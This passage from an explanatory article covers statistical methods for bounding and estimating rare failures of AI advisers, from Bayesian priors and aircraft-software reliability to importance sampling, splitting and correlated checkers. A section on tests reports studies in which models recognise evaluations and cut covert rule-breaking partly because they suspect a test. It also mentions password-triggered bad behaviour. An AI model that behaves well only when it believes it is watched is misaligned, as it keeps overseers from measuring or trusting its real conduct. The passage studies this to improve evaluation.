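| 30,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% |

So a company that will answer a million questions should expect failures even after a clean test of this length.

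The uniform prior also gives a 95% chance that p is below 3/(n + 1), almost the same bound as the rule of three. Unlike the 95% in the rule of three, this is a probability about the adviser, but only for someone who accepts the prior.

Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show how much the result depends on the prior. Radiologists know that an old contrast agent, a substance that makes organs show up on scans, causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, twelve times the old agent's risk. Winkler and colleagues instead chose a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the same as the old agent's, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, their upper bound was 0.11% and their average estimate was 0.022%.

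They object to the uniform prior because it gives even odds that the new agent harms more than half of all patients, which no radiologist believes. But the curve they fitted for their own prior gives about a two-thirds chance, before any patient has received the new agent, that its risk is below one in a million. This is also a strong assumption, though a less obvious one, and it explains most of the difference between 1.8% and 0.11%.

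### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that if a program has run for a given number of hours without failing, someone with no other reason to trust it should give it a 50:50 chance of running that long again without failing. To give it even odds of running for a billion hours without failure, they would need to have already seen it run for a billion hours without failure.

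A strong prior gets around this only by assuming the answer. Suppose a system must have a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and it has run for a thousand in testing. In one of their examples, an observer who ends up at 50% must have started at 46%, so the test added only four percentage points.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated the testing time for a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but one failure is far too few for a good estimate, and the systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

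They also asked whether finding and fixing faults would be quicker. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so each further improvement takes longer. Littlewood and Strigini saw this in tests of a military-style command and control system, where twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold.

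Cars have the same problem, though the target is less strict. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries and crashes are so much more common that a few million miles could be enough to test their rates.

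An AI adviser can be tested faster than aircraft or cars because it can answer millions of questions in parallel. Butler and Finelli considered this kind of fast testing. If a system receives one input a month in use and testers can run one every tenth of a second, they could expect to reach its first failure in 16 days, even if its chance of failing in ten hours of use is one in a billion. But they warned that someone must also decide whether each answer is right, which can take much longer than producing it. If a doctor needs five minutes per answer, checking three million answers takes 250,000 hours, or about 125 years of full-time work.

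Littlewood and Strigini recommended designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on software being extremely reliable. For example, British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow an assumed failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, whatever its developers claimed, so separate safety systems had to provide the rest of the protection.

### Assuming the worst prior

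Few people can honestly give a full probability distribution for an adviser's failure rate, but they may be willing to state one point on it. Conservative Bayesian inference considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that makes the adviser look worst after the test. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the worst prior for the chance that software handles its next tasks without failure.

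Suppose that, before testing, an assessor is 90% sure that an adviser fails on at most one in 100,000 answers, and makes no other claim about its failure rate. The adviser then gives 3,000 answers without a failure. In the worst case, how likely is the next answer to fail?

The worst prior puts the 90% at the top of its range, at e = 1/100,000. It puts the other 10% at a single higher rate x. The chance that the next answer fails is then:

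[0.9e(1 − e)^3000 + 0.1x(1 − x)^3000] / [0.9(1 − e)^3000 + 0.1(1 − x)^3000]

The last step is to find the x that maximizes this. A very high x adds little because the clean test has practically ruled it out, and an x barely above e adds little because failures would still be rare. The worst x is in between, at about 1 in 2,800, where the formula gives 23 in a million. The uniform prior would have given about 333 in a million.

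The result depends on how much the assessor was willing to assert:

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10 in a million | Worst case after 3,000 clean answers, per million | After 30,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 103 | 19 |
| 90% | 23 | 11 |
| 99% | 11 | 10 |

No amount of testing can bring these figures below 10 in a million, because the assessor has asserted nothing about lower rates. An assessor who asserts nothing at all learns nothing from the test, because one of the priors she allows is complete certainty that the adviser fails half the time, which no evidence can change.

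This method makes the assessor's assumption explicit, but the assumption still needs support. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to autonomous vehicles and found that prior knowledge helps substantially if the design justifies strong expectations of safety before road testing. Such knowledge is harder to get for a language model, because its behaviour comes from training and not from a design that engineers can review line by line. If an assessor writes down 90% because the model seems impressive, the result still depends on a guess.

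Which prior is most conservative also depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad note that the worst prior for a claim about the next few answers isn't the worst for other claims about the same software. The calculation above also assumes independent answers, and they report that small departures from independence had a significant effect on the result in related work.

### When the grader makes mistakes

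Everything so far assumes that the grader recognises every failure and never flags a good answer. Suppose instead that the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of good answers, and that the adviser fails once in 100,000 answers. A million answers would then contain about 10 failures, and the grader would raise about 1,000 false alarms. A tester who counted every flag as a failure would estimate a failure rate of about 0.1%, which is a hundred times too high, and would get nearly the same estimate if the adviser never failed.

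If the tester knows how often the grader errs, she can correct for it. Let f be the share of good answers that the grader wrongly flags and s the share of failures that it catches. The share of all answers that it flags is q = sp + f(1 − p), and solving for p gives:

p = (q − f)/(s − f)

With 1,010 flags in a million answers, f = 0.1% and s = 100%, the formula gives a failure rate of 10 in a million, as it should. But it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a small error in either one can make the estimate badly wrong. If f is really 0.095%, the estimate rises to 60 in a million, and if f is 0.11%, it is negative. To measure f to within 5 in a million, the tester would need about 40 million answers that she already knew to be good.

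Even if f is exactly 0.1%, the number of false flags will typically vary by chance by about 32 from one test of a million answers to the next, which is three times the number of real failures. With 10 million answers, the variation and the number of real failures are both about 100. The tester therefore can't measure failure rates far below f without enormous tests.

Sending the 1,010 flagged answers to experts is a much better remedy, since they can rule out most of the false alarms in a few weeks. The experts should expect nearly all the flags to be false alarms. Winkler and colleagues became interested in this kind of problem when Casey, the newborn daughter of one of them, was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. Given their best estimate of the false alarm rate, 1 in 14,000, Casey had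 a 5.3% chance of having it.

Casey's case also shows that using upper bounds everywhere can be unsafe. The rule of three would put the false alarm rate as high as 3/13,000, and using that figure lowers her chance of being ill to 1.8%. Being cautious about the false alarm rate thus leads to a recklessly low estimate of her chance of being ill, which is what mattered to her parents.

Expert review of flagged answers can't recover the failures the grader missed. If the grader catches only a share s of failures, a test of n answers with no flags gives a bound of about 3/(sn) instead of 3/n. In Afrasyab's test of health conversations, GPT-5.5 judged 84% of a sample of replies appropriate, while the stricter of two clinicians accepted only 52%. If that clinician was right, GPT-5.5 caught at most a third of the bad replies, so if it flagged none of 3,000 answers, the bound on the failure rate would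 be about 0.3% at best. The share caught may also be much lower for dangerous errors that look plausible than for obvious ones. If the grader always misses a certain kind of error, s is zero for that kind and no number of answers will reveal it.

### When use differs from the test

Even with a perfect grader, the bound can be misleading if the test questions differ from the ones people ask. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used. An operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and they knew of no way to predict the difference.

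An AI adviser's environment includes the mix of questions it is asked. Suppose questions about rare drug combinations make up 0.1% of the pool from which a 3,000-question test is randomly drawn, but 1% of the questions in use. The test will include three of them on average, so an adviser that gets only these questions wrong, but always does so, has about a 5% chance of completing the test without a failure. In use, it fails 1% of the time, ten times the 0.1% bound.

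This kind of mismatch can multiply the failure rate here by at most ten. If no kind of question is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate under test conditions, so the bound becomes 3k/n. But this holds only if the questions of each kind are equally difficult in the test and in use. A tidy test question about a drug may be easier than a worried patient's message about it. If the test leaves out a kind of question, k has no upper limit, and the tester has to add that kind's whole share of the questions asked in use to the bound.

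### When the model recognises the test

A language model can also change its behavior when it sees signs that it is being tested, as a driver slows down on seeing a police car. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test conversation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline and 50% for guessing.

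A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for covert actions, such as a model secretly breaking a rule or hiding what it had done. Training against such actions cut their rate in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that the situation might be a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

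Suppose a model recognises a share r of test questions and never fails on those. Only the remaining questions reveal anything about its behaviour in use, so the bound becomes:

p < 3/((1 − r)n)

If the model recognises 90% of the questions, 3,000 answers without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1%, not below 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, the answers don't support any upper limit on the failure rate.

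This is a pessimistic model for ordinary advice. If an AI lacks information about a drug interaction, recognizing a test won't supply it, so recognition matters more for errors caused by carelessness or deception than for those caused by missing information. Both studies used AI models from 2025 and mostly artificial situations, so they don't show how often current models answer a patient's question differently when it looks like a test.

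Testers can reduce both problems by drawing their questions at random from users' recent questions. The test then reflects the mix of questions in actual use and gives the model fewer clues that it is being tested. But a new adviser has no past questions to draw from, and even a widely used one may not have received three million of the kind that matters.

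## How can failures too rare for ordinary testing be estimated?

The managers of the chemical plant need an adviser that gives dangerously wrong advice less than once in a million answers, and they can't wait for experts to grade three million of them. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to estimate such rates from a few hundred or a few thousand answers. Their methods use information that ordinary testing discards, such as how close a good answer came to being bad.

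An adviser can fail once in a million answers in two very different ways. Suppose adviser A has a one-in-a-million chance of answering any question dangerously, while adviser B always answers one question in a million dangerously and never fails on the rest. If D(x) is the share of all questions that are question x, and p(x) is that question's failure probability, both advisers have the same overall failure rate:

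P(failure) = Σ D(x) × p(x)

Adviser A's rare bad answers could follow any question, whereas adviser B's failures follow rare questions, and a tester who finds one of those questions needs only a single answer to reveal the failure. Real advisers fail in both ways. ChatGPT Health's 28 misses in 32 replies about one asthma patient look like adviser B's kind of failure, so sampling thousands more replies about that patient would add little.

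### Extending a line beyond the test

A tester who asks 1,000 different questions once each and sees no failures can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. Researchers at Anthropic instead measure each question's failure probability, either by sampling many answers to it or by calculating how likely the model is to give a specific bad answer. Some questions are much more likely to cause a failure than others. They use the highest probabilities found in a small test to forecast the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

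Extending a trend in failure probabilities to rarer questions can give impossible results. Suppose one question in 100 has a failure probability of at least 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability of at least 0.001. The failure probability rises tenfold when the questions become ten times rarer. If this pattern continued, the worst question in 100,000 would have a failure probability of 0.1, but the worst in ten million would have a failure probability of 10, which is above the maximum of 1.

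The researchers avoid this by converting each failure probability p into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises as p rises, but however high it gets, p stays below 1. They then assume that the score rises by the same amount each time the questions become ten times rarer:

| One question in | Score | Failure probability of at least |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −1.93 | 0.1% |
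| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −1.07 | 5.4% |

The forecast for the worst question in 100,000 is therefore about 2%.

To derive the line, let S(ψ) be the share of questions with a score of at least ψ. The method assumes that for high scores:

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

where a is negative. If Q(n) is the score that one question in n reaches, then S(Q(n)) = 1/n, and therefore:

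−ln n = aQ(n) + b

Q(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

(The paper prints ln n − b in the last line, which doesn't follow from the line before it.) In the example, a is −8.0 and b is −22.4. For n = 100,000, ln n is 11.5, so Q is −1.36. Converting Q back with p = e^(−e^(−Q)) gives 2.1%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value tends to follow one of three families of distribution. In one of them, the Gumbel family, the chance of exceeding x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ and β are constants. For large x this is almost exactly e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm is a straight line with slope −1/β. The scores need not belong to this family. The researchers chose it partly by analogy with how steadily a language model's prediction errors shrink with more training, and partly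 because it fitted their data.

They tested the method mainly on misuse. For each of 19 dangerous substances, they generated 100,000 questions meant to draw out instructions, and calculated how likely several Claude models from 2024 were to give one particular answer. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and compared the forecast with the highest score in a larger set. When they forecast from 900 questions to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, including small tests of only 100 questions, 72% were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low.

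A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time. A curve that describes typical questions well can be useless for the most dangerous ones. Both methods also forecast what share of questions would exceed a high failure probability when the test was too small to contain such a question. The straight line missed by a factor of about six or seven on average, and the bell curve by a factor of 2,000 or more.

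A model can word bad advice in many ways, so the probability of one exact sentence is a poor substitute for the probability of bad advice. The researchers therefore also sampled at least 100 full answers to each of 10,000 questions from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The forecasts for the worst question were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, and they correctly predicted whether its failure probability would exceed 50% three times in four. But 100 answers are too few to distinguish a failure probability of one in 1,000 from one in a million, so this test provides little evidence about the forecasts' accuracy for questions that rarely produce bad advice.

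Small failure probabilities can add up to a large risk across many questions. In the example, the 1,000 most dangerous of 100,000 questions each have a forecast failure probability between 0.01% and 2.1%. If people ask each of them once, the expected number of failures is about 0.5, and the chance of at least one is about 40%.

The method's weakness is that its forecast depends on a handful of questions. A test of 1,000 questions provides only one example of the worst question in 1,000. If that question's failure probability had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the line through the two points would forecast 5.9% for the worst question in 100,000. If it had been 0.05%, the forecast would be 0.6%. Fitting ten points instead of two makes the forecast steadier, but another random set of questions could still give quite a different line.

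The experiments also extended the line by at most a factor of about 1,000. A company that tests 1,000 questions and answers a billion would have to extend it by a factor of a million. The researchers expect this to work, but checking it would require generating a billion questions, which would be too expensive. They assumed that the mix of questions is the same in use as in the test.

### Making failures common, then counting them for less

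Importance sampling is an old statistical method for estimating the probability of rare events. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses it to look for rare inputs that make a model produce a certain output. Angell and colleagues used it to measure how often a model gives a rare harmful answer to one question.

Suppose an adviser answers a particular question dangerously once in 10,000 times. A tester who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no dangerous ones. If she does see one, she will estimate a rate of 1 in 500, which is 20 times too high.

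Now suppose she also has a version of the adviser that is more prone to this failure and gives every dangerous answer 1,000 times as often. It fails 10% of the time, so 500 of its answers contain about 50 failures. The real adviser is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those answers, so she counts each one as 0.001 of a failure. Her estimate is:

50 × 0.001/500 = 1/10,000

This is the true rate, with a standard error of about 13%. She would need to sample about 560,000 answers from the real adviser to match that precision.

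In general, let m(y) be the chance that the real adviser gives answer y, let v(y) be the chance that the failure-prone version gives it, and let h(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it isn't. After sampling k answers from the failure-prone version, the estimate is:

(1/k) × Σ h(y_i) × m(y_i)/v(y_i)

The estimate is right on average because the failure-prone version gives answer y with probability v(y), which cancels the v(y) in the weight and leaves Σ h(y) × m(y), the real adviser's failure rate. The failure-prone version must be able to give every dangerous answer that the real adviser can, because the estimate leaves out any answer that this version cannot give.

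Angell and colleagues report that the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, a much smaller reduction than the factor of about 1,100 in the example. Real failure-prone versions don't make every dangerous answer more likely by the same factor, so the weights are uneven, which makes the estimate less reliable.

The result can be misleading even though it is right on average. Suppose the real adviser has two kinds of failure, blatant and subtle, each occurring once in 20,000 answers. The failure-prone version gives blatantly wrong answers 10% of the time, but subtly wrong ones only as often as the real adviser does. In 97.5% of tests with 500 answers, no subtle failure appears, and the estimate is about 1 in 20,000, half the true rate. In the other 2.5%, a subtle failure appears with a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 500. Someone who runs one test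 will therefore probably get about half the true rate, with no sign that anything is missing.

Angell and colleagues first measured how much a short test can miss. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave one answer to each request, choosing the most likely word at every step, it complied with 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it complied at least once with 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B complied with fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B in short tests but with more after about 1,000 answers per request, so a short test can also rank two models in the wrong order.

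Most of the importance sampling estimates agreed with failure counts from 10,000 answers per request. The comparison excluded requests with no failures in 10,000 answers. A count of 10 failures is also compatible with true rates from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. The experiment therefore supports estimates only down to roughly one in 10,000. Some of the method's estimates were as low as 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling on this scale can't confirm.

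A second experiment was closer to ordinary advice. It measured how often two models invented facts (hallucination) or told users what they wanted to hear (sycophancy) in reply to innocent but leading questions, 20 for each fault. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size tested. Its advantage was greater for sycophancy, the rarer fault on these questions. The researchers chose leading questions because most innocent questions produce these faults too rarely for direct sampling to check the estimates.

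### Looking for rare questions

The same weighting works for questions, and a hospital could use it without any special access to the model. Suppose one question in 1,000 concerns a risky combination of drugs, and the adviser gets 2% of these dangerously wrong. A random test of 2,000 questions would include about two of them, with 0.04 expected failures. If the hospital instead makes half of its 2,000 questions about risky combinations, it can expect 20 failures. Such questions are 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure has a weight of 1/500. The estimated rate is:

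20 × (1/500)/2,000 = 1/50,000

This measures a danger the hospital already suspected. It helps little with dangers nobody has thought of, because the other 1,000 questions can rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% among ordinary questions.

Wu and Hilton wanted to search for such dangers automatically. They used very small language models, with one to four layers (current models have dozens), and random text as input. For each of 256 target words or word fragments, they asked how often a random input would make it the model's first choice for what comes next. They first ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model to learn the true probabilities, which were between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Then they gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find much. Importance sampling searched for inputs that favoured the target, then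 corrected for how much more often it had chosen them than chance would.

They also tried a method that doesn't require finding any failures. It splits the model's internal state (the numbers it computes before choosing the next word) into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs. Suppose a failure requires both parts to be unusual, and each is unusual once in 1,000 inputs. A sample of 10,000 inputs will contain about 10 unusual first parts and 10 unusual second parts, but probably no input with both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 are failures, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million.

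This is correct only if the two parts are independent. If they are always unusual together, the true rate is one in 1,000, and recombination underestimates it by a factor of 1,000. In Wu and Hilton's experiments, recombination did better than direct sampling but worse than importance sampling.

They still think methods that analyse a model's internal state are worth developing, because importance sampling works only if the search finds failures. For example, a model might behave badly only when its input contains a particular password. A search is unlikely to find the password, but analysing the model's internal state might still show how probable the bad behaviour is. The same could apply to a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

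### One question, many wordings

Innocent rewording can change a question's failure probability so much that a precise estimate for one wording is almost useless for another. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword 309 of their harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about spreading prejudice, Phi-4's chance of complying rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the most dangerous rewording.

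Some of that gap could be due to the optimizer's curse, since 19% is the highest of 25 estimates. The researchers therefore sampled directly from the rewordings with the highest estimates, and harmful answers did appear sooner.

Suppose people ask a question in 25 equally common ways. The AI's failure probability is one in a million for 24 of the wordings and 19% for the other, so the average is 19%/25, or about 0.8%. A tester who picks one wording at random and measures it precisely has a 96% chance of concluding that the risk is one in a million, which is about 7,600 times too low. She would do much better to sample a few answers to each of the 25 wordings.

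The models should have refused these requests, and a small change of wording may affect a refusal more than it affects a factual answer. Testers would need to measure how much a patient changes her risk by rewording a question about a painkiller, rather than assume that it changes by a factor of 100,000 or that rewording makes little difference.

Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the worst wording in a new set. If a share F of wordings in the test have a failure probability of at most t, the chance that at least one of n new wordings exceeds t is:

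1 − F^n

If 99.9% of tested wordings have a failure probability of 1% or less, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 new wordings exceeds 1%. One test used 30% of 7,725 rewordings to forecast results for the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. The test was easy because the new set was only about twice as large as the old one, and a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both.

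### Dividing a rare failure into steps

Splitting estimates the probability of a rare event by dividing it into stages that are each fairly common. Let s be a score for how close something is to failure, with failure at s ≥ L_K, and choose levels L_1, L_2 and so on up to L_K. Then:

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L_1) × P(s ≥ L_2 | s ≥ L_1) × … × P(s ≥ L_K | s ≥ L_(K−1))

A one-in-a-million failure can be broken into six successive steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. A tester starts with 1,000 runs, of which about 100 reach the first level. She discards the rest and makes ten copies of each survivor. The copies continue at random from that point, about 100 of them reach the second level, and she repeats the process. After six steps she has used 6,000 short runs, and multiplying the shares that reached each level gives about one in a million. If the runs in each step were independent, the standard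 error would be about 23% of the estimate. She would need about 19 million complete runs to get the same precision by sampling directly.

Copies of the same survivor aren't independent, so the real saving is smaller. The method also needs a score that shows which runs are heading for failure.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to half-written answers. Suppose a model has begun 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and two of them have started to dismiss a symptom. The method replaces these two with 50 copies and reduces the other 98 to 50. Each copy of the worrying answers gets a weight of 0.02/50, or 0.0004, and each of the others gets 0.98/50, or 0.0196, so the total is still 1. The model then continues writing all 100. If five of the worrying copies end in dangerous advice and none of the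 others do, the estimated failure probability is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%.

Every word comes from the real model, so there is no need for a failure-prone version. The estimate is right on average however the method groups the answers, but a bad grouping makes it very unreliable. Liu and colleagues tested this on a small model that writes children's stories, with an opening that led to a toxic story about once in 80,000 times:

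| How the method grouped half-written stories | Samples saved compared with direct sampling |
|---|---|
| By the model's internal state at first, later by toxicity score (best version) | 2.2 times fewer |
| By toxicity score throughout | 2.6 times more |
| At random | 5.6 times more |

A toxicity score is a poor guide early in a story, because the first few words seldom show how it will end. The model's internal state is a better guide. Even so, the best version of the method only halved the number of samples needed, and its estimates varied between runs by more than the probability being estimated.

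Liu and colleagues also tested harmful requests on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,024 samples per run. In three categories of harm, their estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the importance sampling method of Angell and colleagues. However, the failures occurred in 0.25% to 3.8% of answers, which is common enough that direct sampling with the same number of answers should have done about as well. The results therefore don't show that the method works for very rare failures.

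The method's clearest advantage is that its samples can be reused if the definition of failure changes. With another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity score at which a story counted as a failure, which raised the true rate from 4.4 to 28.9 per 100,000. When they reused their existing samples, the best versions of their method were off by only 1% to 2%. Importance sampling gave an estimate 58% too low, because its failure-prone version had been designed for the old definition and seldom produced the milder failures. Reusing samples could help in evaluating medical advice, where doctors disagree about what counts as a failure, as they did over the asthma patient.

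### Is it better to guess too high?

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied adaptive multilevel splitting to the small models and rare inputs that Wu and Hilton had studied. The method is adaptive because it sets each level based on the scores so far. After each step, it moves the copies at random while keeping them above the current level, so that they cover different possibilities.

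Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so the researchers changed the model's internal state instead. To keep these states realistic, they used a statistical description of the states that ordinary inputs produce. The estimate is only as good as this description, which may allow some states that no real text would produce.

Importance sampling often found no failures for the rarest targets and gave an estimate of zero. Recombining parts of internal states tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest targets. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from target to target.

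Which method is best depends on how much worse it is to guess too low than too high. Wu and Hilton had scored an estimate e of a true probability t with the loss:

t/e − ln(t/e) − 1

An estimate ten times too low gets a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high gets 1.4. An estimate of zero gets an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided this by using the true probabilities to adjust the estimates, but a tester in practice wouldn't know those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

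When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, splitting was the best method on two of the three models and tied for best on the third. Recombination's estimates were usually too high, so it beat splitting when underestimates were penalised heavily.

For the woman on the blood thinner, underestimating the risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. She would still be better off adding her own safety margin to the most accurate estimate available than using a method that happens to overestimate the risk, because she would know how large the margin is.

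Angell and colleagues describe another method, from 2026, by Dorman and colleagues. It takes a random walk through possible answers, favouring those a grader scores as closer to the rare behaviour. Dorman and colleagues tested it on how readable a model's stories were, not on safety. Parulekar and Liu cite work from the same year that calculates probabilities without running any samples, sometimes more accurately than sampling does, for networks with random, untrained settings. No one has shown that this works for a trained language model.

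### Who can use these methods?

Most of these methods need access that users don't have. Importance sampling over answers requires the probability of each answer under both the real model and the failure-prone version, which Angell and colleagues built from the model's own internal settings. The best versions of the half-written answer method use the model's internal state. A developer has this access, and an outside auditor can get it if the developer cooperates, but a hospital that rents a model over the internet usually can't.

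A hospital could still extrapolate from its own questions using only sampled answers, but it needs more answers when failures are rarer. If the AI fails on a question once in 10,000 times, the hospital needs about 10,000 answers to that question to see even one failure. It can get by with fewer answers overall by dropping questions that are clearly not among the ten most dangerous, as researchers at Anthropic suggest.

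The evidence also comes mostly from models far simpler than today's AI advisers. Wu and Hilton, like Parulekar and Liu, used models with at most four layers. Angell and colleagues left out models that reason before answering and conversations with more than one turn, though many people now get advice in these ways. Parulekar and Liu warn that their approach is not "a formal safety-certification method". The plant managers therefore shouldn't trust an estimate of one in a million as much as they would if it came from three million answers without a failure.

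All these methods need a grader, and some are more sensitive to its mistakes than an ordinary test. In the importance sampling example, the failure-prone version still gives good answers 90% of the time, so each good answer has a weight of about 1.1. If the grader wrongly flags one of the 450 good answers, the mistake adds 1.1/500, or about 0.2 percentage points, to an estimate that should be 0.01%. An expert should check every flagged answer with a large weight.

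Most of the experiments asked whether a model had complied with a request it should have refused, which a grader can often judge from the reply alone. But a grader has to know the right advice to recognise wrong advice. A pharmacist can decide once whether a painkiller is safe with a blood thinner, and a simple program can then check thousands of replies against that decision. This lets a developer measure the failure probability on a few hundred important questions, but only those an expert has already answered.

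## How much risk does a second opinion remove?

The managers of the chemical plant can't easily show that one adviser gives dangerously wrong advice less than once in a million answers. They might instead consult two advisers that are each wrong once in a thousand, act only when the two agree, and multiply 1/1,000 by 1/1,000. That multiplication is correct only if the advisers' errors are independent, and they seldom are. The general rule is:

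P(both wrong) = P(adviser wrong) × P(checker wrong, given that the adviser is wrong)

Suppose an adviser and a checker are each wrong 1% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of cases. If the checker misses 40% of the adviser's errors, both are wrong in 0.4% of cases. The checker is right 99% of the time either way, so its overall accuracy is a poor measure of how much risk it removes.

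| Share of the adviser's errors that the checker misses | Both wrong | Risk falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 10 |
| 40% | 0.4% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 1.1 |

This share is 1 − d in the earlier rule for when to check before acting. A hospital can measure it by testing the checker on the adviser's known errors. If the checker catches all of 30 unrelated errors, the rule of three puts its miss rate below 10%, which supports a tenfold reduction in risk. To claim a hundredfold reduction, the checker would have to catch all of 300 such errors, and a good adviser may not have made that many yet. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failure rates are extremely low.

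### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers once hoped to build very reliable systems by this kind of multiplication. In N-version programming, several people each write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

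Researchers had 27 students at universities in Virginia and California each write a program that decides, from radar data, whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a program they trusted. Six programs never failed, and 23, including those six, were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 127 expected if their failures had been independent.

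Some pairs were much worse than that average. Program 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times, and program 20, from California, failed on all of those tests. Program 20 was right 99.9% of the time but would have caught none of program 8's failures. Programs 6 and 22, by contrast, failed together 15 times, compared with the 11 expected if their failures were independent.

The students had made the same mistakes without talking to each other. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can test whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for 180. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, all 37 on tests that the first also failed. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs.

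The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience, although the program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several shared faults. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson objected in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had described it inaccurately. In the original paper, they concluded only that several versions may still be better than one, but by less than if their failures were independent.

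### Hard for one, hard for all

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs written independently can fail together. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen programmer's program fails on input x. If two programmers work independently, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives:

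P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the two failure rates gives (average of θ)², which omits the variance of θ. That variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty makes joint failures more common than this product.

This is enough to produce the 40% in the example above. Suppose 2.5% of questions are hard, and the adviser and the checker each get 40% of the hard ones wrong and everything else right. Each is then wrong on 1% of all questions. But the adviser makes errors only on hard questions, so when it is wrong, the checker has a 40% chance of being wrong too. Adding more checkers of the same kind also helps much less than it would if their errors were independent. Five would all be wrong on about one question in 3,900, rather than one in 10 billion.

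A majority vote can be less reliable than a single opinion. If 60% of advisers get a question wrong, one adviser chosen at random has a 40% chance of being right, but the majority of 15 chosen at random has only a 21% chance.

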